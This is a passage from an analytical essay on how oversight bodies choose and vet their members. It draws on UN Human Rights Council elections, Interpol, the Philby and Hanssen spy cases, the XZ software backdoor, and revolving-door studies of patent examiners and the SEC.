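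Burundi was among the winners, with 160 votes, the fewest of any candidate. Its government has spent years silencing critics through killings, disappearances and torture, according to CIVICUS Lens' *The UN Human Rights Council at 20* (2026), published by an international alliance of civil society groups. Of the 193 states entitled to vote, 33 withheld their support, but an unopposed candidate loses only if at least 97 do so. Burundi would also have won under Annan's two-thirds rule, which would have required 129 votes.

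In the first election, in 2006, 64 states ran for the 47 seats. By 2010 there were 14 candidates for 14 seats. CIVICUS Lens counts five elections since 2006 without a contest in any region, and in most of the others at most two of the five regions had a contest.

Regional groups have ordinary reasons for agreeing on a list of candidates. It spares neighbours a public fight and lets each government know when its turn will come. African states traditionally rotate their seats, as the political science site Good Authority points out. An abusive government can get a seat by waiting its turn, without anyone plotting to protect it. Any better-behaved neighbour that wants to stop it must break a regional bargain and risk losing.

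Belarus came close to getting a seat this way in 2007, when it and Slovenia were the only candidates for two Eastern European places. A coalition of campaigners looked for a rival, and Bosnia and Herzegovina entered late under American pressure and won, as Vakatova (2023) recounts in *The United States, Russia, and China in the United Nations Human Rights Council*. Bosnia's entry didn't change the criteria, but it let voters reject Belarus without leaving a seat empty.

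Much more powerful states have lost later contests. Russia lost to Croatia in 2016 by 112 votes to 114. Saudi Arabia came last of five candidates for four seats in 2020, with 90 votes. It ran again in 2024 and lost to the Marshall Islands by 117 votes to 124. Russia's 112 votes and Saudi Arabia's 117 were both above the absolute majority, so either country would have won comfortably on an uncontested list.

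After invading Ukraine, Russia got only 83 votes in October 2023 and lost its bid for a seat. China won a seat unopposed the same day. Magnier reported speculation in *China elected to UN Human Rights Council as Russia's bid is rejected* that China would have lost a contested race. That is doubtful, since China had won one in 2020, when Saudi Arabia came last. Cuba also won a contested race in 2023. Contested elections let voters reject a candidate, but a government with enough allies or money can still win.

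### Whether the members got better

The 2006 reform improved the membership only slightly. In the Commission's last year, 30% of its members were "not free" on Freedom House's scale. By 2009 the figure for the Council was 17%, according to a study by Eric Cox that Vakatova cites. But the share of "free" states rose only from 47% to 49%, and most of the fall in the "not free" share was matched by a rise in the "partly free" share.

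Chilton and Golan-Vilella (2016), in *Did the Creation of the United Nations Human Rights Council Produce a Better "Jury"?*, used a finer measure, human rights scores that combine thirteen sources and correct for rising reporting standards. The scores run from about −3 to 3, and one point is one standard deviation. From 1998 to 2005, Commission members averaged 0.57 points below other UN states. After the reform, the gap shrank to 0.37. The gap over the whole period, 0.47, is roughly the difference between Moldova and Greece in 2010.

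The averages hide large differences between regions. African members of the Council scored slightly better than other African states after 2006 (0.24 against 0.11), even though Africa almost never held a contested election. Asia-Pacific members scored 0.93 points below their neighbours. Western members scored 0.48 below theirs, though Western governments were probably not seeking seats to avoid scrutiny. Large countries run for such bodies more often than small ones, and several of the best human rights records belong to small countries with few diplomats to spare. This may also explain some of the Asia-Pacific gap.

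So a poor average record among members does not prove that states seek seats to protect themselves, since it also fits the simpler explanation that big states want seats on every UN body.

Chilton and Golan-Vilella's evidence on elections is more useful for designing a rule. They compared winners and losers in the Asia-Pacific and Western groups from 2006 to 2012, and found that the winners of contested elections usually had better records. But across all regions, 21 of the 35 regional elections in those years had no more candidates than seats. Voters seem willing to pick the better state when they have a choice, but too few good candidates run. Much of the harm comes from good candidates staying away, as the honest students in Bogotá did when they avoided the job with real cash. Chilton and Golan-Vilella add that some states may stay away because they expect to lose, in which case getting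 them to run would achieve less than one would expect from the figures.

The limit on consecutive terms has worked more reliably than the moral criteria because applying it requires no judgment. When the 2026 election was held, CIVICUS Lens rated freedom for civil society as "closed", its worst category, in three of the 15 states whose terms were ending: Burundi, China and Cuba. Burundi was re-elected and was the only state elected that year with that rating. China and Cuba had to leave because they had served two consecutive terms. Both have returned after a year's break before, and both can stand again in 2027.

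### How members use their votes

A Council member may vote on its own case. In September 2016 the Council voted 19 to 7, with 21 abstentions, to set up a commission of inquiry into killings and torture in Burundi. Burundi, then serving an earlier term, voted against. It was a member again ten years later, when the Council voted 22 to 7 to renew the mandate of its special rapporteur on Burundi, an independent expert who reports on the country (Ncube 2026, *Burundi Loses 22 to 7 Vote on UN Rights Monitor*). Days later the General Assembly gave Burundi its new term.

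A seat on the Council gives a government one vote in 47, which is poor protection if it has few allies. States with more influence have protected themselves better, including one that did not hold a seat.

Keeping Saudi Arabia off the Council evidently did little to protect the Council's inquiry into the war in Yemen, where a Saudi-led coalition was fighting the Houthi movement. In 2017 the Council appointed a group of experts to investigate the war, and they reported likely war crimes by all sides. Saudi Arabia lost its bid for a seat in 2020. In October 2021 the Council voted 21 to 18, with seven abstentions, against renewing the experts' mandate, the first time it had voted down a resolution. Bahrain, which belonged to both the coalition and the Council, voted against renewal, and The Guardian later reported allegations that Saudi Arabia had won other votes with threats and inducements.

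China's case came a year later. In August 2022 the UN's human rights office reported that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in the Xinjiang region might amount to crimes against humanity. Western states asked the Council only to debate the report, and on 6 October it refused by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. China voted against the motion, which would still have failed by 18 to 17 if China had been recused. Most of China's protection came from other governments, some of which feared scrutiny of their own human rights records or relied on Chinese loans and trade.

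Studies of many votes find a similar division. In *Preferences or blocs?*, Hug and Lukacs (2014) examined the Council's contested decisions in its first four years. They found that countries with blemished records introduced the controversial proposals, and that European Union members voted very differently from states that violate human rights. A state's own preferences explained its votes better than its bloc did. They concluded that the Commission's problems had come back.

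*Trojan horses in liberal international organizations* (Meyerrose and Nooruddin, 2023) is about democracies that have become noticeably less democratic. Eligibility rules handle this group badly, because a check when a state is elected to the Council would miss a later decline. The authors count 14 such countries among the Council's members between 2006 and 2021, including Brazil, Hungary, India, the Philippines and Venezuela. These states were more likely than others to vote against resolutions that named and criticised a particular country. The votes do not reveal their motives, though, because many governments, including some with little to fear, object on principle to singling out countries, and a state may vote no to please an ally.

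Abusive states do not control the Council. It has set up 40 investigative bodies since 2006, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *UN Human Rights Council Elections for 2026-2028 and the Responsibility to Protect*. In October 2025 the Council extended seven country mandates, including those on Afghanistan, Sudan and Russia (UN Geneva, 2025). In July 2026 it kept its investigator on Eritrea by 23 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions. Typically, a minority votes yes, a handful vote no and the rest abstain, so an inquiry survives unless its target can persuade many of the abstainers to vote no, as Saudi Arabia apparently did.

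Protection therefore depends more on power than on membership. In Meyerrose and Nooruddin's voting data, Syria was the target 30 times out of 120, Israel 29 times and Belarus ten. China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States were never targets.

Some of the Council's critics also object to its focus on Israel, which affects how their criticism should be read. *The United Nations Human Rights Council*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, contrasts the old Commission's attention to Israel with its minimal scrutiny of Sudan, China and Cuba. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Council in both his terms, accusing it of bias against Israel. UN Watch, which judged five of the 14 candidates in 2025 unqualified in its *Evaluation of UNHRC Candidates for 2026–2028* (2025), campaigns on the same issue. Their complaint has some basis, since 29 out of 120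 is a large share for one country. A critic who mainly wants the Council to leave one government alone is not a neutral judge of who should sit on it, but organisations with quite different politics, such as Human Rights Watch and ISHR, also objected to the uncontested lists.

### The case for letting abusive governments in

In December 2004, a panel of senior figures appointed by Annan proposed giving every UN member a seat on the Commission instead of setting eligibility rules. The panel thought disputes about membership crowded out the real work and that setting criteria would make them worse. It also thought universal membership would underline that every state had already committed itself to human rights by joining the UN. A column in FindLaw called the plan inadequate, joking that known robbers should not be hired as cops.

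Supporters of inclusion have a good answer to the joke. Police have authority over robbers whether or not the robbers accept it, but the Council can rarely enter a country without its government's consent, so it relies on being hard to dismiss. If only governments with excellent records could sit, a condemned state would call the verdict the opinion of a club of rich democracies, and many of its neighbours would agree. That excuse is weaker when African or Asian states with troubles of their own vote for an inquiry. Chilton and Golan-Vilella themselves accept that some large countries with poor records may bring valuable perspectives as members, and doubt that closing the gap completely would be desirable.

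Some also hope that a seat on the Council will improve a government's conduct, because it attracts attention and the government has to deal with its critics every day, but the evidence for this is thin. Sachs found that among the most repressive regimes, those with seats on the Commission improved more over the next five years than those without. But the overthrow of Amin in Uganda and the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe accounted for the difference, and membership of the Commission caused neither. More recently, CIVICUS Lens' *Russia kept out of UN Human Rights Council* pointed to Vietnam, which jailed several environmental activists after winning its seat.

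The argument that no state has a clean human rights record is harder to answer. Human Rights Watch criticised Brazil and Ukraine as well as Burundi after they won seats in the 2026 election, according to *Human rights groups criticize uncontested election of 15 countries* (Associated Press, 2026). It cited Brazil's police, who had killed more than 6,500 people in the previous year, and Ukraine's unjust prosecution of civilians who had done permitted work under Russian occupation. A strict eligibility rule would leave few states eligible, while voters could apply a vague one selectively to exclude their enemies and excuse their friends.

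The best reply is to exclude states for refusing to cooperate rather than for having a poor record. A government with brutal police can still admit investigators, answer their letters and attend its own review. If it does, the Council can do its work there, and the government has accepted the authority it wants to exercise over others. A state that bars the Council's investigators has not accepted that authority, yet as a member it would vote on where to send them. Cooperation is also easier to check than good conduct, and any government can start cooperating within months, whereas a bad record takes years to repair. ISHR took roughly this approach in 2023, when it said that no candidate had a perfect record but that China, Russia and Burundi were manifestly unsuitable under the membership criteria.

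This test would miss some abusers, because a government might still invite inspectors if it is confident that its victims are too frightened to talk. Unlike Burundi, though, such a government gives the Council at least some chance of catching it.

### Interpol's presidency

Interpol, which passes information and arrest requests between the police forces of 196 countries, is nearly the reverse case, because its presidential elections have had real contests but no human rights criterion. The president is an unpaid, part-time official who chairs the executive committee, while a secretary general runs the organisation day to day. Authoritarian governments still have an interest in the post, because they have used Interpol's notices to pursue exiles and dissidents.

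In November 2018 Alexander Prokopchuk, a general in Russia's interior ministry, was the favourite to become president of Interpol. After an outcry from Western politicians and Kremlin critics, delegates chose Kim Jong-yang of South Korea instead. The post was vacant because the previous president, Meng Hongwei, a Chinese vice-minister of public security, had disappeared on a trip home. A Chinese court later jailed him for bribery.

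Three years later, a similar outcry failed to stop delegates from electing Ahmed Naser al-Raisi, a senior official in the interior ministry of the United Arab Emirates, over a Czech rival. Two British men had accused him of responsibility for their torture in Emirati custody. The Emirati authorities denied the allegations. He served his full four years, and in November 2025 delegates elected Lucas Philippe, a French police officer, to succeed him.

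The two contested votes went different ways, so competition alone was not a reliable safeguard. In 2021, campaigners raised serious allegations, but no rule required Interpol to examine them before the vote. The limits on the office probably protected Interpol more than its elections did, because a part-time president does not decide individual requests.

### Making an eligibility rule work

The Council's present rules could do much more if every election were contested. Diplomatic Courier's *How Serial Rights Abusers Are Elected to the Human Rights Council* suggests putting every eligible state on the ballot automatically, so that a region could no longer protect a candidate by keeping rivals off the ballot. But a state that does not want a seat may serve badly, or may quietly ask others not to vote for it. A smaller change would be to require each region to nominate at least one more state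 than it has seats, though a region could comply by nominating a token candidate that never campaigns. Either change would improve on an election in which 33 states withheld their votes from Burundi without affecting the result.

Voters also need measurable criteria. ISHR already rates candidates against 17, including whether they cooperate with UN experts and pay their dues on time. In 2026 only six of the 15 candidates met most of these criteria, so a rule requiring a majority would have left nine seats empty unless the regions had found better candidates. A workable rule would start with two or three minimum conditions, such as having admitted the Council's investigators within the past few years. It should count completed visits, not invitations, because a government can issue an open invitation and then never agree on a date. Officials should apply the rule before the vote, because governments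 that trade votes in elections would also trade them over eligibility.

Some members will pass every test and then change, so the rule needs a way to remove them. The General Assembly has suspended only two members, Libya in 2011, while Muammar Gaddafi's forces were attacking protesters, and Russia in April 2022. Suspension requires two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. The vote on Russia was 93 to 24 with 58 abstentions, and would have failed if abstentions had counted. Such a vote can remove a government that has shocked the world, but it is poorly suited to a member that slowly stops answering letters. An automatic penalty would work better in that case. For example, a state that refuses entry to the Council's investigators could lose its vote until it lets them in.

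## Vetting candidates with hidden or open ties to the overseen

A person's allegiance can stay hidden for decades. Vetting, which means checking a candidate's past, finances and associates, is supposed to uncover such allegiances before an appointment. It helps less when candidates are open about their ties. If a former banker applies to regulate banks, the tie is already known, and the appointing body has to decide how much it matters.

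### The Soviet agent who ran Britain's anti-Soviet section

In 1944 MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, put Kim Philby in charge of Section IX, its new unit to counter Soviet espionage. Soviet intelligence had recruited him in London ten years earlier, as Coffey recounts in the CIA's journal in a 2015 review of two Philby histories.

Accounts differ on whether Philby sought the job. *How Philby Stabbed Into the Heart of British Security* (1967), a newspaper investigation, reports that the head of MI6, Stewart Menzies, asked him to take it. According to EBSCO's *Kim Philby*, a reference article, Philby had Soviet orders to get into the section and manoeuvred to become its head. Philby told much the same story in his memoir, describing how he turned his superiors against the obvious candidate, Felix Cowgill. Both accounts may be true, because a skilful candidate can arrange to be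 asked. An appointing body therefore shouldn't relax its vetting just because it made the first approach.

MI6 barely checked Kim Philby when he joined in 1940. Valentine Vivian, a senior officer who had been a colleague of Philby's father in India, vouched for him, according to the Dublin Review of Books. A fuller check could have found that Philby had been an active socialist at Cambridge and had married an Austrian communist in 1934. MI5, the domestic security service, had noted in 1933, in a file on his father, that Philby belonged to the university's socialist society, according to *Special Bulletin* on the intelligence history website Coldspur. Coldspur's *Kim Philby* points out that the same file later recorded an MI6 vetting form for Philby himself.

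A vetting officer who read that file might still have passed Philby, since plenty of students had been socialists and then grown out of it. Philby had also spent the later 1930s building a right-wing reputation. He joined a society for friendship with Nazi Germany and reported the Spanish Civil War from General Franco's side, and Franco gave him a medal.

Philby benefited from the post within about a year. In 1945 Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Istanbul, offered to defect and name Soviet agents in Britain. MI6 gave the case to Philby, who warned Moscow and took three weeks to reach Turkey. By then Soviet agents had seized Volkov and his wife. The couple were executed in Moscow, according to The National Archives' *Confessions from the Cambridge Five*, which describes MI5 files released in 2025.

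Philby also became the boss of Jane Archer, an investigator who had interviewed a Soviet defector in 1940. The defector had told her that a Soviet agent had worked in Spain as a journalist for a British newspaper. Philby, who fitted that description, gave her less investigative work.

Philby came under suspicion in 1951, when two other Soviet agents, Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, fled to Moscow. MI6 forced him out that July. In December a barrister, Helenus Milmo, questioned him closely, and the transcript runs to 89 pages. He often had no answer, but he didn't confess. The foreign secretary cleared him in Parliament in 1955, and his old colleagues then found him newspaper work in Beirut and used him as an agent there.

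Proof came only in 1962, partly from Flora Solomon, an old friend of Philby's, who told MI5 that he had tried to recruit her before the war. No vetting officer had asked her in 1940, because candidates choose their own referees. Philby partially confessed in January 1963 and escaped to Moscow soon afterwards.

His friends in British and American intelligence believed in him for years, Coffey notes, while the people convinced of his guilt were mostly from outside his social circle, including MI5 officers from different backgrounds. Friends know a candidate better than strangers do, but they also have more to lose if they find out they were wrong. Strangers should therefore do the vetting and choose at least some of the people they interview.

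### The FBI spy who studied the FBI's spy problem

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 with a clean record, a business degree, an accounting qualification and several years in the Chicago police. The FBI's background investigation gave no sign that he would become a spy. He volunteered his services to Soviet military intelligence in November 1979, according to *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. For the FBI as a whole, he was therefore a case of conversion after he was hired.

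When Robert Hanssen became a supervisor in the FBI's Soviet Analytical Unit in 1987, he had already been spying for the Soviet Union on and off for eight years. The unit studied Soviet espionage, which made it the most important one he infiltrated. He told the inspector general that he had found the post "overwhelmingly attractive" because it gave him such wide access to secrets.

By then the FBI was trying to learn who had betrayed Valery Martynov and Sergei Motorin, two KGB officers whom Moscow had executed for spying for the bureau. In 1988 it had two analysts reread decades of reports from defectors for hints of a Soviet spy inside the FBI. Hanssen had given both men's names to the KGB, and according to Wise's *Spy*, he prepared and oversaw the study.

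According to Pluta's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants*, that July Hanssen gave the KGB a top-secret FBI review of past allegations that Soviet spies had infiltrated American intelligence. He may not have needed to sabotage the search for spies. The inspector general describes a two-year study of old allegations, very likely the same project, that started with the 1950s and worked forward. By late 1988 it had reached only the 1960s, and the FBI abandoned it the next summer.

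In 25 years the FBI never gave Hanssen a polygraph test or asked him to disclose his finances. It reinvestigated his background once, in 1996. The investigators did not interview him, had no access to his personnel file or credit reports, and interviewed mainly references he had supplied. Several warning signs emerged anyway, but nobody resolved them.

In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. He told a supervisor, who dismissed the matter. A few years later Hanssen broke into his colleagues' computer files, then reported the break-in as a demonstration of weak security, and nobody questioned it. When technicians later found that he had tried to install password-breaking software, he said he had been trying to connect a colour printer. Neither computer incident went into his security file.

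Hanssen also searched the FBI's case database for his own name and address to see whether anyone was investigating him. The system could log such searches, but the FBI looked at the logs only after an allegation of wrongdoing.

The FBI meanwhile spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer. It never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees, despite evidence that the spy might be one of them. It finally identified Hanssen by buying the KGB's file on him in Russia for $7 million, Wise reports. The FBI then lured him back to headquarters, where it could watch him, with a job in computer security, and arrested him in February 2001.

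### Earning control of XZ

XZ is free software for compressing files, and many versions of Linux depend on it. A maintainer of such a project decides which changes other people can make to the code, so the job is partly oversight. For years Lasse Collin did it alone and in his own time, according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*.

In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements to Collin, the maintainer of XZ. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces what followed, message by message. In the spring of 2022, unknown people began complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to bring in a new maintainer. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. Many of the complainers' email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in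 leaked data, so these people were probably invented to push him into sharing control.

Collin offered the role himself, but under pressure that the candidate or an ally had very likely organised. At the end of June he called Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer, and by the end of the year Jia Tan could change the code directly. In March 2023 Jia Tan also redirected alerts from a Google bug-testing service to themselves.

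Jia Tan added the malicious code in February 2024, almost 28 months after first contributing, and hid it among test files that reviewers were unlikely to read closely. The code would have let an attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in. Jia Tan then urged Linux distributors to adopt the new version, and more unknown accounts backed the request.

The only check on Jia Tan had been the quality of the work, which was good. Nobody had verified Jia Tan's identity, which is normal among software volunteers. Andres Freund, an engineer from outside the project, found the attack in March 2024 after noticing unusually slow logins on a test machine. Distributors withdrew the software within days, apparently before anyone had exploited it.

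### What vetting can and cannot catch

A thorough background check might have stopped Philby, but it would not have stopped Hanssen in 1976, because he had not yet started spying. Jia Tan had no past to check. An organisation that plans ahead can pick someone with a clean record or give its candidate years to acquire one, as the Soviets did with Philby, so better background checks mainly remove careless infiltrators.

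Checking past records will probably fall well short of the 94% catch rate needed in the earlier hypothetical example, because the overseen know what the records should look like.

Alternatively, candidates could try to prove themselves by their work over a long trial period. This separates honest from dishonest candidates only if the dishonest ones find the trial harder or less worthwhile to pass. Suppose the trial lasts *T* years, the post is worth *V* to a candidate, and each year of good work takes effort *c*, measured in the same units as *V*. The candidate will complete the trial if *V* is greater than *c* × *T*.

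Running XZ is worth far more to someone who wants secret access to a vast number of computers than to a volunteer, who gets some satisfaction and a reputation among programmers. An intelligence service can also pay an employee to wait. Lengthening the trial therefore drives away honest volunteers first. Good work shows that candidates are competent, and it is a reasonable basis for giving them more responsibility, but not for ending review of what they do.

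This makes checks after appointment more important than checks before it. The later checks look at conduct that a disloyal overseer finds hard to avoid. Hanssen put KGB money into a savings account in his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. He told the inspector general that a serious financial disclosure rule would have deterred him more than any other measure. His claim deserves some caution because he was a convicted spy, but the account in his own name supports it.

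The inspector general made 21 recommendations, including annual financial disclosure, closer checks on people with unusually broad access, and automatic alerts when employees search to see whether they are under investigation. The alerts are particularly attractive because they are cheap and an innocent employee seldom has a good reason to make such searches repeatedly. Six years after Hanssen's arrest, the FBI had a new unit to look for spies in its own ranks but had not fully adopted the measures for tracking suspicious behaviour by staff, according to Fox News' *FBI Still Vulnerable to Moles 6 Years After Robert Hanssen Arrest*.

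The case for polygraph tests is weaker. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow in the same years as Hanssen, passed two. Many innocent people also fail. In a 2003 example from the US National Research Council, with 10 spies among 10,000 employees, a test tuned to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees. FBI leaders had rejected random polygraphs in the 1990s largely because of false positives, but the inspector general recommended them anyway. A failed test may be a useful reason to look at someone's bank records, but it is a very poor reason to dismiss them.

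Suspicion also does damage. In the Hanssen case, the CIA suspended an innocent officer for nearly two years. Malcolm Gladwell has argued that the hunts for traitors after Philby's exposure did more harm than Philby and his fellow spies. The New Republic's *What Malcolm Gladwell Gets Wrong About Spying* disputes this. Nobody can settle the comparison precisely, but an oversight body that treats every employee as a suspect will lose good people. Routine checks that apply to everyone with the same access do less harm because they don't single anyone out.

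### Joseph Kennedy and the case for insiders

Far more candidates have open ties than hidden ones. In 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt chose Joseph Kennedy, a wealthy speculator, to lead the new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Kennedy had made money from stock pools, in which traders bought and sold a share among themselves to push up its price, then sold to the public. He had joined one as recently as 1933. Congress had just outlawed such manipulation, and the SEC's job was to enforce the ban. Reformers were appalled, and Roosevelt reportedly replied that it takes a thief to catch one.

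Kennedy left after about fourteen months, and historians generally judge his chairmanship a success. He brought in capable reformers, including the future Supreme Court justice William O. Douglas. He also persuaded large companies that had been holding back to start issuing securities under the new rules. A professor or a prosecutor would probably have found that harder, because executives trusted Kennedy to understand their business.

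Kennedy's position was very different from General Gutiérrez's in Mexico. The pools had mostly been legal when he took part in them, so honest enforcement of the new law threatened him little. He was already rich and his remaining ambitions were political, so he did not need a job from the firms he regulated. And because his past was public, journalists and his fellow commissioners knew which favours to look for. These facts did not guarantee good conduct, and his example proves little about other speculators, but they show why an open tie can be less dangerous than it looks.

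Another, more ordinary argument for insiders is their expertise. Someone who has prepared a company's accounts knows where the company could hide a loss. An oversight body without such people would depend even more on the firms it oversees for information. Marginal Revolution's *Revolving Door Patent Examiners* (2018) argues that government should be able to draw on the best people in the private sector, and that firms unsurprisingly want to hire people with government experience.

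Critics worry that regulators will go easy on an industry out of old habit or in hope of a future job there. Moves between regulators and industry are common. Over five years, former SEC employees filed 789 notices that they planned to represent outside companies before the agency, sometimes within days of leaving, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. More than half came from former enforcement staff. But these figures don't show whether such moves change regulators' decisions, which is what most of the argument is about.

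### How a future job changes an official's decisions

Patent examiners provide the clearest evidence that ties to the overseen affect decisions. Examiners decide whether inventions deserve patents, and often leave later to work for firms that apply for them. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) used data on more than a million decisions by the US Patent and Trademark Office and found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them.

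This does not prove that the examiners were seeking jobs. An examiner might admire a firm's work, and for that reason both approve more of its applications and later join it. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at firms that never hired the examiner but were near the one that did. People often choose where to live before they choose an employer, so an examiner who hoped to move to a particular city would have reason to please several firms there. In their summary for the Cato Institute, they report that examiners treated these neighbouring firms with much of the same leniency. Admiration for one firm would not explain that, although a liking for all the firms in the area still could.

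The timing fits too, since the effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners and weaker in recessions. The affected patents also made broader claims, and later patents cited them less often, which suggests they were worse. Together, these findings are good evidence that the prospect of a job made some decisions more lenient, probably without anyone making a deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann note in *Revolving doors and regulatory capture* that economists had previously known little about how common such exchanges were.

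SEC lawyers seem to respond differently. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues followed the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They examined whether lawyers who want private jobs go easy on the other side to win friends there or fight harder to show their skill.

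The results mostly supported the second prediction. Lawyers who later joined private law firms had tougher results on three measures: the share of investors' losses that the SEC recovered, the likelihood of criminal proceedings, and the likelihood that the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers based in Washington showed some sign of leniency.

One weakness of the study is that talented lawyers may both win more and get better job offers, in which case the prospect of a job did not cause their toughness. The sample also includes only cases that the SEC brought, so it can't show whether anyone dropped a case to please a future employer. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that the prospect of a private job always weakens enforcement.

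The difference between the two groups probably comes from who sees their work. A trial lawyer faces opposing lawyers in court, and those lawyers' firms may want to hire someone who has just beaten them. An examiner who rejects a weak application impresses almost nobody, while one who grants it pleases the firm that filed it. If this is right, the revolving door is most dangerous where decisions are routine, hard for outsiders to judge, and valuable to the firm concerned. Many inspections and audits are closer to that description than to a trial.

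Leaders raise a separate problem because they set the priorities that junior staff follow. In *Revolving Elites* (2019), the law professors James Cox and Randall Thomas argue that research on the SEC has focused too much on staff who leave and too little on the leaders of its enforcement division. The SEC used to promote many of these leaders from within, but has increasingly hired them from elite law firms that defend large companies. Such lawyers may be honest and still regard their former clients' habits as normal. Leaders' backgrounds are only indirect evidence of how they behave, but a leader's leniency would be much harder to detect than an examiner's because it would consist largely of investigations that nobody opened.

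### Bans, delays, disclosure and recusal

An outright ban on hiring from the industry, or on leaving for it, removes the most obvious temptation but also sacrifices the most expertise. A field as large as accounting can bear that loss, because an oversight body can train people itself or recruit them from universities. In a small and fast-moving field, such as advanced AI testing, a ban could exclude most of the people who understand the work. It would also discourage honest specialists from joining, since they would be giving up the rest of their careers in the industry.

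A cooling-off period is a temporary ban. US law, for example, imposes a one-year ban on senior federal officials lobbying their former agency and on senior bank examiners working for a bank they recently examined. The delay reduces the value of a future job, but a firm can still keep an unspoken promise to provide it after the year ends.

Suppose an expert earns $150,000 a year at an oversight body and could earn $400,000 in the industry. A rule that makes her spend a year without work before moving costs her $400,000. If the oversight body keeps paying her salary that year, her loss falls to $250,000 and the public pays $150,000. This seems a reasonable price for a post with real power over firms, but it would be wasteful for junior staff who decide little.

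The patent study suggests that a cooling-off rule covering only the firms whose applications an examiner had handled would miss favours to those firms' neighbours. Extending the rule to the whole industry would catch more of these favours but put off more experts. For powerful posts, the wider rule is probably worth it. For ordinary examiners, it might be better to recheck a random sample of the decisions they made in the year or two before leaving, especially those involving their new employer and similar firms. This would lose almost no expertise and give examiners who know about it a reason to be careful.

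Disclosure is even less burdensome. Overseers can report past employers, investments and job offers, and former staff can report whom they now represent. The SEC's notices made it possible to count how many former staff did such work. However, disclosure does nothing if nobody reads the forms, and it depends on honest answers. Philby would have listed his membership of the Anglo-German Fellowship but not his work for Soviet intelligence.

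An oversight body can keep an expert and remove the conflict of interest by restricting which cases they handle. A former employee of a firm can inspect its competitors but not the firm itself, and anyone who plans to discuss a job with a firm hands over its cases first. The second rule would have applied to the PCAOB employee who allegedly passed inspection plans to KPMG while seeking work there, although someone willing to leak secrets might also have hidden the job search.

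Recusal works less well for senior posts. A chair who spent twenty years at the largest firm in an industry may have to sit out the most important cases, when the body most needs leadership. Recusal also doesn't stop an overseer from helping a former employer by being harsh to its rivals, as Gutiérrez did for the Juárez cartel. For these posts, someone with experience at several firms or in a neighbouring industry is usually a better choice, even if they have a little less inside knowledge. Technical staff can supply much of the missing knowledge and advise on cases without having the power to close them.

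## Choosing who appoints the overseers

Good vetting can produce an honest shortlist, but it does little good if someone the oversight body investigates makes the final choice. Suppose that 22 of the 23 candidates on a shortlist are honest and one has something to hide. An appointer who picked at random would choose that one about 4% of the time. A minister who fears an investigation, and knows which candidate is compromised, can choose that one every time. A timid or grateful candidate might protect him nearly as well.

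Overseers can be appointed by politicians, elected by voters, chosen by a panel that includes outsiders, or drawn by lottery. Anyone under oversight who wants to sway the choice has to influence different people under each method, and some are much harder to influence than others.

### Politicians who choose their own auditors

Brazil's state audit courts check how officials handle public money and can punish those who break the law. Elected politicians appoint some auditors with few restrictions, while others are career officials with more protection from politics. *Can Politicians Police Themselves?* (Canello, Hidalgo and Lima-de-Oliveira, 2016) compares the two groups using a natural experiment with an element of chance, so it is unlikely that one group had easier cases. The political appointees punished lawbreaking politicians less often, especially politicians from their own party.

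Auditors still favoured politicians even where the law required executives to choose them on merit and professional qualifications. We would expect this if executives can usually find a friendly candidate among the qualified ones. The interview study *Fighting or supporting corruption?* describes how Brazilian elites use senior appointments to bring their private interests into the audit courts, and how the appointees then weaken audit findings. Interviews can't show how common this is, but they fit the statistical results.

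Political appointment is easier to defend when the appointee will not oversee the appointer. Roosevelt had little to fear personally from the SEC when he chose Joseph Kennedy to run it, and voters could blame him if Kennedy failed. A governor who appoints the auditors of the governor's own accounts has more at stake personally.

### Elected enforcers

Electing overseers takes the choice away from the officials they oversee. *Transparency, wages, and the separation of powers* (Azfar and Nelson, 2007) describes a laboratory game in which a president could take public resources and a law enforcement officer could expose the theft. In some versions the players elected the officer, and in others the officer was appointed. Elected officers worked harder to expose corruption than appointed ones.

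The voters did less well when they chose presidents. They rarely re-elected a president the officer had caught, but they tended to favour those who had merely been lucky. Voters can punish misconduct once somebody exposes it, but they may struggle to judge an official whose results depend partly on chance.

*To Serve the Community or Oneself* (Barr, Lindelow and Serneels, 2003) used a similar game with nursing students in Ethiopia to compare elected monitors with monitors drawn at random. One of the eight players played the health worker, who secretly received between one and six valuable tiles, mixed them with worthless ones, and passed six tiles to the community. The health worker could keep valuable tiles by passing on worthless ones. A monitor could then turn over up to four of the remaining tiles, paying 5 birr (about 60 cents) for each. If a valuable tile turned up, the health worker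 lost everything they had kept and could not hold the job in the next round.

In an experimental game, players acting as health workers stole less when they faced an elected monitor. Monitors made more effort when they had to seek re-election, and voters tended to keep those who had made more effort. The published version, *Corruption in public service delivery*, also reports that elected monitors were more vigilant. Students with more experience of Ethiopia's public health service did worse as both health workers and monitors when the game was presented as a health service, which is slight evidence against relying on insiders.

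These results show that wanting to keep a job can make an overseer work harder. They are much weaker evidence about who would run for the job, because both candidates in each Ethiopian election were chosen by rolling a die. Nobody campaigned, and the health worker had no vote. In a real election, a rich target can pay for a candidate's campaign, and exposed candidates have more reason to campaign hard, as the bigger investors did in the Konstanz experiment.

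Who votes also matters. In the game, the voters were community members, who were the victims of the theft. A contested election protects the UN Human Rights Council much less, because the governments that elect it are the ones it oversees.

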